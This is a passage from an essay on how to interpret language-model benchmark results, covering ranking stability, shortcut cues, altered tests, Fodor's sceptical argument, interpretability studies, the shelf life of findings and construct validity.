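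Some evidence from text supports this too. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that on MNLI and the reading test SQuAD, changing the mix of test items affected rankings less than scores. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that the leading model on an 899-question test stayed first in 94% of random samples containing half the questions. Gaps of less than about 2 points between models were unreliable.

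Brittlebench reports less reassuring results. A single harmless edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two neighbours swapped places, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving the first model to fourth place gives 0.66. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or blank lines. With worked examples, these figures rose to 0.95–0.96 and 0.73 respectively. Several of the six models were close in ability, so they could change places more easily.

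The stability of image rankings is also weak evidence about anti-test sets, because a new test built in the old way contains the old cues. Suppose one model follows a cue that points to the right answer 90% of the time, and would be right 70% of the time from content alone. Another model ignores the cue and is right 80% of the time from content. The first model scores 90% on the original test and on any faithful copy of it, 70% when the cue is removed, and 10% when the cue is reversed. The second scores 80% on all of them, so it ranks below the first on the original test and above it on the altered ones. The classifiers trained on Bible translations changed rank in a similar way.

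Hardt himself thinks that rankings have become less dependable for language models. Developers train them on different and often unknown data, so a weaker model may be better prepared for a particular test. Many benchmarks also combine scores from several tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can then change the order of the top ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

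His remedy for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before the test. This should make comparisons fairer, but it does not remove shortcuts. If the shared data contains a cue, fine-tuning gives every model the chance to learn it, as it did with "honestly" in the review experiments. A fair comparison of how well the models use content would still need a neutral test.

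## From an accuracy drop to a claim about understanding

Once researchers have ruled out harder items, faulty answer keys and chance, an accuracy drop is good evidence that a model relies on a shortcut. Sceptics go further and conclude that the model does not understand the task. Their argument has two premises:

- Anyone who understands a task still gives the right answer after a change that leaves the answer the same.
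- The model often gives a wrong answer after such a change.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, however well the model scores on the usual test.

Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes the fullest case of this kind. He first argues that high scores prove little, because developers design and train models to do well on famous benchmarks. He compares this to coaching people for an IQ test, which raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks.

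Fodor then turns to altered tests. GPT-4 scored almost 100% on some versions of a test about people with false beliefs and 0% on two slightly different versions. On a logic problem, its accuracy fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and changed the order of the premises. Fodor comes close to stating the first premise when he writes, in discussing GSM-Symbolic, that new names and irrelevant information should not affect a system that has properly learned to solve arithmetic problems.

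Fodor's best evidence is an experiment in which BERT was trained to solve logic puzzles. It was almost perfect on new puzzles from the generator that made its training puzzles. When the researchers drew puzzles from the same range of possibilities by a slightly different method, accuracy fell, almost to chance on the harder ones. BERT had learned statistical patterns that came from the generator and had nothing to do with logic. Fodor points out that any sample of a complex problem contains such patterns, so nobody can remove them all. But BERT was trained for this task on puzzles from one generator, and a model that has learned from many kinds of problem may depend less on the quirks of one source.

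### Fodor's doubts about reasoning models

Fodor wrote in February 2025, when reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were new and independent tests of them were scarce. As he understood their training, these models generate many candidate solutions and learn to select the most plausible. He thought this would teach them to imitate the steps of reasoning without learning the structure of a problem.

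He also distrusted the companies' own results. OpenAI had helped to fund FrontierMath, a benchmark of new maths problems, and had at least some of the solutions. His distrust was reasonable and justified running independent tests, but it was not evidence of how they would turn out. The argument from training also has a gap. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the task a model trains on reveals little about how the model performs it.

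Fodor's other evidence concerns the reasoning steps that models write out. In one experiment, researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a model's reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, the model still gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time. In another, training a Llama model to write out its steps raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%, but meaningless filler in place of the steps raised it to 94%. Fodor concludes that much written reasoning is justification after the fact.

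However, an unchanged answer after a planted mistake has two possible explanations. The model may not have used its written steps, or it may have detected and corrected the mistake. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in the reasoning of 13 models. Arithmetic errors lowered the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, so those models were using the steps. Larger models lost much less accuracy, which either explanation could account for. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are mostly robust to interference in their written reasoning, though changes to its style affect them.

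Later research supports Fodor's suspicion of the written steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answer. Written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a problem. But the model's internal process may still be sound, just as a person can solve a problem well and explain the solution badly.

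### People fail on altered problems too

The first premise, taken literally, is not true of people. In the Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in psychology, people see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

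The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and the cards show beer, cola, an adult's age and a child's age. The logic is the same, so the answer is beer and the child's age. Few people would conclude that someone who missed the 7 does not understand the word "if". Psychologists disagree about whether the two versions pose the same problem, and this dispute also arises with altered benchmarks.

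Fodor accepts that people make mistakes when their attention lapses or a problem overloads their working memory, but he holds that models fail for very different reasons. The first premise then becomes the more modest claim that someone who understands a task makes few mistakes after a harmless change, and that those mistakes look like slips. Testing this claim requires looking at which items a model gets wrong as well as how many.

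Both BERT and online workers took HANS, the inference test built around word overlap. The sceptical argument is strong for HANS because the overlap rule explains BERT's mistakes but not the workers'. It is weaker for the altered medical questions and the tests of haiku and game theory, because no comparison group of people took them.

If understanding allows for occasional mistakes, a drop can make understanding less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppose 80% of models that rely on a shortcut would lose at least 20 points on an altered test, and so would 20% of models that understand the task. Someone who thought the two kinds of model were equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of a shortcut from 50% to 80% after seeing such a drop. If the new wording is so confusing that 60% of the models that understand the task would also lose that many points, the estimate should rise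 to only 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)).

### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows or can do, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Someone who can add may still get a sum wrong in a noisy room. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a study in which researchers gave a language model syllogisms, arguments whose conclusion follows from the form of the premises, whatever they are about. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits. The researchers found a group of components that processed the logical form correctly, but components that responded to the content outweighed them. The model would therefore do badly on a test of implausible syllogisms,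 even though part of it works out the logic correctly.

Someone could also use the distinction between competence and performance to blame every failure on performance, so a claim of hidden competence needs its own evidence. One way to get it is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether accuracy recovers. For example, a short description of the relevant concept partly restored multimodal models' accuracy on questions about pictures. Another way is to find the sound method inside the model and show that it influences the answers. Finding the right information with a probe is not enough, because the model may not use that information.

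The difference between lacking an ability and failing to show it may matter little to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. If a model names the wrong treatment whenever a question is oddly worded, its ability to identify the right one does not help the patient.

### Shortcuts and sound methods in one model

Some sceptics attribute language models' success to memorized answers and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply with evidence that models can generalize. Their first example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. At first the network memorized its training sums and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

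Beckmann and Queloz explain what it had learned. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, with 113 steps in a full turn. It combines the angles for the two numbers, a and b, with the rule

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

and the matching rule for sines. Moving 55 steps and then 71 goes once round the circle and ends at 13, so the network never has to work out the remainder separately. It does the same on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds the results, which makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours.

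The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training to measure the general method and the memorized answers separately. The general method formed while the network still held the memorized answers, but accuracy on new sums became almost perfect only later, as training removed those answers. For a while, the network had a sound method and still did badly on new sums, so failure on a task does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

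Goldstein and Levinstein's other example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers removed all games that began with one of them from the training data. The model did equally well on the missing games, so it had not just memorized whole games. It could still have used local shortcuts, because games with different openings probably share many small patterns of discs. Later analysis suggests that it does rely on a very large number of narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state.

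Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this analysis. They suggest that in such cases a model does represent the world, but in an extremely complex way that depends heavily on context. That may be true, but a defender could say it about almost any failure, so the suggestion needs support from experiments on the model's internal workings.

Both examples involve models trained on a single task. They show that training a model to predict can produce a general method, but they do not show that a chatbot uses one to answer inference questions. Beckmann and Queloz report that full-size language models usually apply several methods at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines a link from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general with a strong link from Jordan's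 name to basketball.

The link to basketball resembles a co-occurrence cue, while the preference for sports depends on the kind of answer the sentence requires. A model like this can have both a shortcut and a sound method for the same task. A test that reverses the cue shows which one determines the answer when the two conflict.

### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz use these studies to replace the yes-or-no question with three levels of understanding:

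- Conceptual understanding means having one internal feature for a thing, however a text describes it. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.
- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts and keeping track of changes. Researchers could read the whole board from the Othello model's activations. When they edited the activations for one square, the model chose moves that fitted the edited board.
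- Principled understanding means having a general rule in place of many separate cases, as the network for modular addition did.

On this account, a failure can be evidence against understanding at one level without being evidence against it at another. GPT-J wrongly named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, but it may still have had an adequate concept of Bell Labs. The small models that could not combine facts about invented people knew the facts but lacked a general method for combining them.

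Philosophers have long held that the deepest understanding rests on a few simple principles, so a critic may object that thousands of narrow rules do not amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, while a model can store a great many rules. This answers the complaint that the rules are inelegant, but a collection of narrow rules can also miss new cases that a general rule would cover. Altered tests remain a good way to find these gaps.

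### How long a finding lasts

The second premise, that the model fails after a harmless change, is about a particular model at a particular time. Most of the failures Fodor describes come from GPT-4 or older models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested how well such results last by retesting 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

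They repeated each experiment's set-up on all the models and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then calculated how much of the original effect remained:

e = effect on the trend line at September 30, 2026 / effect in the original paper

A finding has "expired" if e is 0.2 or less. For example, a finding of a 20-point accuracy drop expires when the trend line reaches 4 points.

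| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing two-step questions, favouring longer answers when judging |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring a model's own answers when judging |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer hold. One was that language models failed at arithmetic in another number base, which is a kind of altered test because the method stays the same while the answers to familiar sums change. The later result suggests that the original failure was not a permanent limit of language models.

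"Expired" describes the trend line. The original result may still have been correct, and the effect can still be strong in individual current models. With only nine findings, a different verdict on one would change the share of expired reasoning claims by 11 points.

Contamination is another complication. Queen and Zou reused the original set-ups, some of which had been public for years, and developers may have trained their models to avoid well-known failures. A model trained to count the letters in "strawberry" may have learned little about counting letters in general. Testing with new alterations of the same kind would show whether the ability itself has improved.

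Claims about current models often rest on tests of older ones. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes an audit of 40 publications and similar records, in which the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. In a blog post on Queen and Zou's results, Turner (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that tested only GPT-4o but concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question.

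However, age alone does not make a result obsolete. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* distinguishes a measurement of a past model, which can stay correct indefinitely, from an inference about current models, which needs updating. A mechanism may also outlast the models in which researchers first found it. Training still rewards any cue that predicts the answer, and in November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found signs that recent models, including Grok 4.7, use familiar cues.

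### A proof that no benchmark cue could supply

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, at most five pairs can be, when the points form two equilateral triangles that share a side. The difficult question is how fast the maximum grows as n becomes very large.

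A benchmark cue works because it correlates with answers that the test's makers already know. Nobody knew the answer to this problem, so the model could not have found it in an answer key, a set of options or a memorized solution. The model also could not plausibly have guessed a long proof correctly. The result is hard to reconcile with Fodor's view that reasoning models only imitate steps and cannot learn a problem's structure well enough to generalize.

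Researchers still disagree about how the model did it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Quanta Magazine that it reasons as a person would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts the achievement but suspects that reasoning models mainly perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. In his view, they combine steps that resemble those in their training data. But human mathematicians also build proofs from familiar steps, and combining such steps into a correct proof of something new differs from following a cue on a test.

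The proof is weaker evidence about other tasks. Mathematics is unusual because people or software can check whether an argument is correct, which gives developers a clear signal for training. No comparable check exists for whether a comment expresses joy or excitement, or which of two reasonable treatments is better. Training on such tasks can more easily leave a model relying on a cue that is usually right.

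A single proof also shows what a model can do at its best, while an altered test measures how reliably it performs a task. A model that can prove a famous theorem may still wrongly subtract five kiwis from a total because the problem mentions that they are small. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, tells Quanta that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call this reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them when they cannot check the answers.

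### What a claim of understanding needs

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. GSM8K, for instance, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its score is the share of school word problems for which a model gives the expected number. A claim about reasoning needs evidence that connects this score to that ability.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, most of them recent and none later than 2024. The 29 expert reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Some of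 these categories required judgment, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers read by two reviewers.

Bean and colleagues also explain how a sound exam can become a poor benchmark. The American mathematics exam AIME does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would handle larger numbers.

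Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Two reasoning tests should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less closely with those from a test of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same capability. Rankings on BBQ, a social bias test, agreed more closely with those on the reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

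Because models rank similarly on different capability tests, a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. This agreement does not prove that the tests are invalid. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a much larger model is usually better at almost everything, which would make any two capability tests agree.

Suppose someone wants to claim that a model understands negation in English sentences. The claim would need several kinds of evidence, each of which deals with a different alternative explanation:

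| Evidence | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| A definition of what counts, such as drawing the right conclusions from sentences with and without "not" | The test measures something else, such as knowledge of grammar terms |
| New items in which "not" is equally common with every label | The model remembers the items or treats "not" as a sign of contradiction |
| The same items with harmless edits | Any unusual wording confuses the model |
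| Results from people on the same items | The items are ambiguous or too hard |
| Other tasks, such as rewriting a sentence to mean the opposite | The model has learned one question format |
| Enough items to give a narrow margin of error | The score is due to luck |

Researchers with access to the model's activations can also run a more direct test. They can find the feature that represents negation, switch it off and check whether the model now treats "the bridge is not open" as if it meant "the bridge is open". The claim should also include the model version, the test date and how often the model still gets negation wrong.
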